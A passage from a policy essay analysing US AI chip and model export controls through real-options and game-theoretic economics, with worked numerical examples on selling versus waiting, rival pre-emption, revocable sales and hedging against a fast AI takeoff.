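The November rule comes closest. According to its summary, the Commerce Department will monitor countries for evasion and could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export-control system, or bans on particular companies. The monitoring is a signpost and the penalties are contingent actions, but the summary doesn't give a trigger, which would specify how much evasion leads to which penalty. The omission may be deliberate, because a country that knew the limit could tolerate smuggling just below it, but it also means that nobody can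 tell later whether officials acted late.

None of the stated conditions depends on how fast AI is advancing or how far behind China is, although the choice between frontier-first and adoption-first strategies depends mainly on those two things. The June order responded to a possible fault in particular models, and the November rule responded to the way companies were getting around old controls. If AI progress had stalled in 2025, officials could have issued almost the same texts for the same reasons.

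A defender of the policy could answer that officials have learned anyway. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend in which controls on computing for China have grown stricter since October 2022, though unevenly. Officials dropped a worldwide system that partners disliked, found out where chips were getting past the controls, and then targeted those places. When the worry about Fable 5 passed, they allowed it again. A government that reacts to evidence without a written plan may still do better than one that never updates its plan.

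That defence works reasonably well for smuggling, where the aim stayed the same and the evidence grew, but much less well for the chip licences. Within nine months the government banned the H20, allowed it for a share of the revenue, and then opened the way for the more powerful H200. No new finding about Chinese chips or the speed of AI accompanied these steps. The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule followed a change of president, and a new president is entitled to new aims. But if the previous administration had stated the rule's aims and the evidence behind its limits, companies could have seen whether the new one disagreed about the facts or had different aims, and better predicted what it would do next.

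American policy has been flexible but not adaptive, except in a small way on smuggling. Flexibility is still valuable, since a government that can act in three days has a better chance in a fast takeoff than one that needs a year. But it doesn't ensure that anyone will use that power at the right time.

An explicit aim would help even in setting numerical limits. The Diffusion Rule's ceiling on data centres rose each year, which makes sense if the government wants to stay ahead, because the largest American sites were growing too. If the aim is to deny a rival some dangerous ability, the limit should fall over time, like the limit on training costs discussed earlier. The November rule fixes its limit at 12 million points. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every eight months, the rate invented for that example, then two years from now a Chinese company could do with 12 million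 points what would take 96 million today.

BIS has not yet finalized that rule, so it could still add a date for reviewing the limit, specify which measurements the review will use, and publish how much diversion from a country would trigger each listed penalty. Each addition would take a sentence or two, and none would stop officials from acting sooner in an emergency.

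## Does flexibility still pay when rivals and partners react?

In their basic form, the three methods assume that the future does not depend on the plan. That is reasonable for sea-level rise, but rivals and partners can react to an AI strategy. A Chinese supplier may take a market that the United States leaves open, a partner may refuse chips that Washington can switch off, and export controls may change how fast rivals catch up.

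Economists have worked on this problem since the early 1990s. In *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues (2010) describe three stages in how analysts value investments. Static models fix the income in advance. Dynamic models, including real-options analysis, let managers respond to events. Option games also let managers and their competitors respond to each other.

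### When a rival may sell first

Grenadier (2000), in *Option Exercise Games*, called the neglect of competitors a notable failure of real-options analysis. Under standard theory, a property developer should leave a plot empty until building on it would be very profitable, but a developer who fears that others will build first has to start much sooner. In a 2002 paper with the same main title, Grenadier modelled firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, and found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting, so that firms invest almost as soon as they expect to break even.

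In the sell-or-wait example, an irreversible sale gains 10 if takeoff is slow and loses 30 if it is fast. With competition as strong as in Grenadier's model, the exporter would sell at once if the chance of a fast takeoff were up to 25 percent, instead of up to about 12 percent.

Weaker competition has a smaller effect. Keep the chance of a fast takeoff at 20 percent, and suppose that a rival takes the whole market during the year with probability *q*. Then

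value of waiting = 4.8 × (1 − *q*)

Selling now is worth 2, so waiting is better only if *q* is below about 0.58. If the rival is equally likely to arrive in any month, that limit corresponds to a risk of about 7 percent a month. The limit is lower if the rival's chips are dangerous too. If the exporter loses 15 in a fast takeoff when the rival has supplied the buyer, waiting is worth 4.8 − 7.8*q*, and *q* must be below about 0.36 for waiting to be better.

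Smit and Trigeorgis, in *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value of Technology Investments*, show how competitors can push each other into investing too early. In their example, a factory costs $80 million and is worth $100 million today. In a year it will be worth either $180 million or $60 million. A firm with an exclusive licence gains $20 million by building at once, but waiting and building only if the factory's value rises makes the licence worth $37 million. If two firms have the same opportunity, they share the value equally when they make the same choice, but if only one builds now, it takes all the value. The table gives their gains in millions of dollars.

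| | B waits | B builds now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 18.5 each | A gets 0, B gets 20 |
| A builds now | A gets 20, B gets 0 | 10 each |

Firm A does better to build now whatever B does, because it gains $20 million instead of $18.5 million if B waits, and $10 million instead of nothing if B builds. The same is true of B, so both build and gain $10 million each, when they could have had $18.5 million each by waiting.

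But the result depends on the numbers. If the licence were worth more than $40 million, half of it would be worth more than being first, and each firm would prefer to wait if it expected the other to wait too. The sell-or-wait example meets this condition, because 4.8 is more than twice 2. Two identical exporters who split the gains and losses could therefore both wait, but only if each put the chance of the other selling early below 29 percent. Their problem would be a lack of trust, which negotiation might reduce.

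Smit and Trigeorgis describe a computer maker that waited too long. In 1990 the American company Digital decided to delay selling its Alpha processor because it did not know which standard customers would adopt. Intel's Pentium became the standard and took 80 percent of the market, although the Alpha was three to four times as powerful.

Competition can also delay investment. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, model a market where the second firm to enter pays at most half what the first one paid, because it can learn from the first. Each firm then waits for the other, and both enter too late. An AI exporter might be in this position if the first supplier had to train engineers and persuade regulators, and later suppliers benefited from that work. Greater uncertainty usually delays investment too, but Mason and Weeds (2005), in *Can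 Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, found that it can bring investment forward when firms benefit both from investing first and from each other's investments.

For AI exports, *q* probably depends on the product. The Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion piece supporting the American exports programme, says that a country's choice of AI supplier is nearly impossible to reverse once its hospitals or power grids depend on it. That may be true of hospitals, but it clearly isn't true everywhere. Lawfare, a national-security publication, reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many competing models, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. A rival can evidently take this kind of market quickly, but the users could also switch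 back.

Chips are harder for a rival to supply than models. In a public comment, FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, described China as lacking a domestic supply of chips. A country short of chips at home cannot fill many data centres abroad, so delaying a chip sale by a year is less risky for an exporter than delaying access to a model.

### When buyers want a promise

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that negotiators can strengthen their position by giving up options. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. The seller must now accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller can't see the bet, the buyer has given up flexibility without gaining any bargaining power.

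Promises also depend on giving something up. Schelling points out that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. This right helps a company borrow, since few people would lend money to a company they could not take to court. A chip exporter with an unlimited right to stop deliveries has a similar problem, because a partner country about to spend billions on buildings and power lines wants to know that the chips will arrive and keep working.

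The American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models shows how partners react when a supplier withdraws access. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that the order applied equally to Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. French and German intelligence agencies turned to European companies. Riehl's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* (2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer that presents itself as an alternative to American suppliers, described a "huge" number of inquiries.

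The inquiries may not have led to contracts, and Cohere had an obvious reason to publicise them. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026) also describes European governments as still demanding access to American models while building their own defence AI. They seem to have sought a second supplier rather than leaving the first. That still weakens the exporter's position, because a customer with a second supplier loses less when the first cuts off supply, so cutting it off prevents less of the harm.

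The sell-or-wait example shows how large a discount for uncertain supply the exporter can afford. Suppose a revocable sale avoids 80 percent of the loss in a fast takeoff, leaving a loss of 6, and call the slow-case gain *G*. The sale's expected value is

0.8*G* − 0.2 × 6 = 0.8*G* − 1.2

If buyers don't mind the terms, the slow-case gain *G* is 10 and the sale is worth 6.8, compared with 4.8 for waiting. If buyers pay less or buy less, *G* falls, and the sale is at least as good as waiting only while *G* is 7.5 or more. The exporter can therefore lose up to a quarter of the slow-case gain before waiting becomes better. If a rival might arrive, waiting is less attractive, so the exporter can accept a larger discount.

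| Chance that a rival takes the market in the year | Value of waiting | Lowest *G* at which a revocable sale is as good as waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 58% | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Above 58 percent, the best alternative is an irreversible sale worth 2, so the lowest acceptable *G* stays at 4. Pre-emption therefore favours selling quickly on revocable terms over waiting, provided that the rival does not win the customer by offering irrevocable terms.

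Commitment can discourage competitors as well as reassure customers. *Rivalry in uncertain export markets* (Dewit and Leahy, 2004) models a home firm and a foreign firm that can each invest before or after they know how strong demand will be. A firm that invests early gives its rival a reason to produce less, but it cannot adjust its investment if demand is weaker than expected. Early commitment therefore becomes less attractive as uncertainty grows. In an earlier version (Dewit and Leahy, 1999), when the home government cannot commit to its own trade policy, the foreign firm gains more from committing early than the home firm does. The policy in the model is a subsidy rather than a ban, but the result suggests that a government that keeps changing its export rules may help foreign competitors.

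A single choice can sometimes offer both commitment and flexibility. Smit and Trigeorgis cite work by the economist Xavier Vives on factories that can make several products. Such a factory commits a firm to a market without tying it to one design. An exporter could similarly guarantee a partner a fixed amount of computing power for ten years while keeping the right to decide where the chips are. The partner would then have only a freeze to worry about.

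### When the policy changes the odds

If a strategy affects which future arrives, the analyst needs a separate set of probabilities for each strategy:

expected value of *s* = sum over all futures *f* of P(*f* given *s*) × payoff of *s* in *f*

The basic calculation uses the same P(*f*) for every strategy. The invented payoff table from the discussion of RDM shows how much this assumption can matter. In a fast takeoff, restriction is worth 90 if copying is hard and 40 if it is easy, while staged exports are worth 70 and 50. With a 60 percent chance that copying is hard, restriction averages 70 and staged exports average 62.

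Suppose Jensen Huang is right that restrictions push China to build up its own industry, and that restricting lowers the chance that copying is hard to 40 percent. Restriction is then worth 60, less than staged exports. The two would be equal if the chance fell by only 16 percentage points. If restriction instead raises the chance to 70 percent, it is worth 75. An analyst who ignored restriction's effect on this chance would recommend restriction in every case. Comparing regret does not solve the problem, because restriction has no regret in the future where copying is hard, even if restricting makes that future less likely.

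The evidence on chip controls is mixed. Lawfare argues that three years of tightening controls did not create a lasting gap between American and Chinese AI. The gap narrowed as Chinese developers reached or came close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost, and the attempt to protect the American lead may have sped up its erosion. A proposal on rebuilding.tech for conditional controls adds that a blanket ban has to cover every country suspected of smuggling, which risks pushing supply chains away from American technology. FDD, by contrast, describes China as still dependent on industrial espionage, smuggled parts and investments in the Gulf, which suggests that the controls were hurting and that Chinese industry had not yet replaced what they blocked.

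Neither account shows what would have happened without the controls. A narrower gap could result from talented engineers and published research, and chip smuggling may continue for years while a country builds its own factories. The lag has hardly changed, according to the rough figures available. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) put the leading open models about half a year behind the frontier in July 2025, and Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for cybersecurity was six or seven months. These estimates measure different things, so the comparison could hide a real change. It seems plausible that the controls would backfire over ten years, though this is unproven over three, which is a reason to include backfire in a model with a wide range of possible effects, including zero.

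Rivals may also respond to what they think a policy means. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that "reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression". A government might prepare a site for a giant training campus, reserve chips for its own use and draft an order to freeze exports, all as insurance, but Beijing could see these steps as the start of a race.

Whether such a hedge is worthwhile depends on how much it changes the rival's behaviour. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the rival races, and that a race would cost the exporter 30. The expected loss is 6. If the chance of a race stays the same, a hedge that costs 1 and reduces the damage to 20 lowers the total expected cost to 5. The hedge breaks even if it raises the chance of a race to 25 percent. At 30 percent, the total is 7, and the exporter is better off without the hedge.

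Smit and Trigeorgis explain why rivals might respond in opposite ways. When firms compete through capacity, one firm's expansion usually leads the other to produce less. When they compete on price, one firm's cut usually leads the other to match it, and both earn less. Nobody knows which pattern better describes China's response to American AI investment. Four years of chip controls have not clearly started a race, which is weak evidence against the fear of provocation. But the United States has not yet tried the hedges that would look most threatening.

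### Can planners allow for reactions?

Analysts can treat a rival's response as one more uncertainty. The probability *q* does this most crudely, because it treats the rival's arrival as chance and, as Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues point out, doesn't explain the rival's reasons. Smit and Trigeorgis go further by putting a small game at the end of each branch of the decision tree. They work out what each competitor would choose and use the results as the payoffs. An RDM study could similarly run every strategy against rivals who ignore it, match it, back down or sell first.

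This fails when analysts don't know what the rival wants, and different assumptions about its costs or beliefs can lead to different outcomes. A rival also chooses its response deliberately, not at random. Suppose a strategy earns 80 against four possible responses and 10 against a fifth. It looks robust because it averages 66 and does well in 80 percent of the futures, but a rival who has studied the plan may well choose the fifth response. Analysts should therefore report the result of the most damaging response separately. They shouldn't assume that the rival will always choose it, because what hurts the exporter most may also hurt the rival.

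The exporter can also make a firm promise with stated exceptions. Suppose buyers' distrust has reduced *G* to 7, so the revocable sale is worth 4.4, less than waiting. The exporter then agrees to pay the buyer 5 if it ever cuts off supply, and lets the buyer sue for the money. If the exporter cuts off supply only in a fast takeoff, its expected payment is at most 1. If the guarantee raises *G* to 9, the sale is worth 5 after subtracting the expected payment, slightly more than waiting.

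Schelling's work suggests that such terms should refer to acts both sides can see, and leave little room for judgement. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with especially sound policies and less to others. The plan was not believable because the agency had not set the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. Small penalties are also more credible than large ones. A threat to delay a tenth of next month's chips after each failed inspection is easier to believe than a threat to end the whole contract.

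These conditions work for smuggling or poor security, but much less well for a fast takeoff, because the evidence would be disputed and the takeoff might be over before many small steps could add up. Compensation is also a poor substitute for computing power when it is needed most, so the buyers most worried about a freeze may not accept it. An exporter who could avoid a loss of 24 by stopping deliveries would do so whatever the contract said. Buyers know this, so they would find it hard to believe the government's promise to continue deliveries through a takeoff.

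A government can keep some of its flexibility hidden by training staff, drafting orders and reserving domestic computing power without mentioning any of this in its contracts. Buyers then have less reason to demand a discount, and rivals have less to react to. There is some theoretical support for this in a model of market entry by Chevalier-Roignant, Huchzermeier and Trigeorgis, who found that firms' ability to observe and respond to each other's moves can leave society worse off. But their result concerns the total for everybody, so it doesn't show that a firm gains by hiding its moves.

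A hidden capability cannot deter a rival or reassure a partner, and it looks worse than an open one if somebody finds it. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that was inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. Preparation at home can reasonably stay private, but a secret switch in chips already sold abroad would be much riskier, because its discovery could damage every other sale. The essay recommends more openness, starting with joint work on verification and safety standards. Such work could make a hedge look less like a race, if the rival agreed to take part.

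### Does hedging spread effort too thinly?

Critics of hedging can argue that a country that prepares for every future will be well prepared for none. They are right when a measure needs a minimum scale to work. Suppose a government has ten units of money and expert staff, and each of five hedges needs four units to have any effect. Splitting the units equally gives each hedge two and achieves nothing, but the government could complete two hedges if it chose only those. RDM and real-options analysis do not prevent this mistake if analysts assess each measure separately and never check whether the budget covers them all.

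A rival that commits everything to one aim makes the problem worse. AI Frontiers describes a possible scenario where the United States guards its best models while China, unable to close the gap, spreads cheap ones as widely as it can. Suppose the exporter has ten units to spend and the rival has six, and that the contests for the frontier and for foreign markets each go to whoever spends more. If the exporter spends five on each, the rival can spend all six on foreign markets and win there.

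The exporter can avoid this by holding resources in reserve. Once the rival puts its six units into foreign markets, the exporter can respond with seven and still win at the frontier with three. The reserve is also a hedge, but it lets the exporter concentrate effort once it knows where the effort is needed. This works only if the exporter can see the rival's move and respond before the contest is over. A government can redirect money and new chips within months, but power stations, trained inspectors and a partner's trust take years to build, so it has to choose in advance which of these to build.
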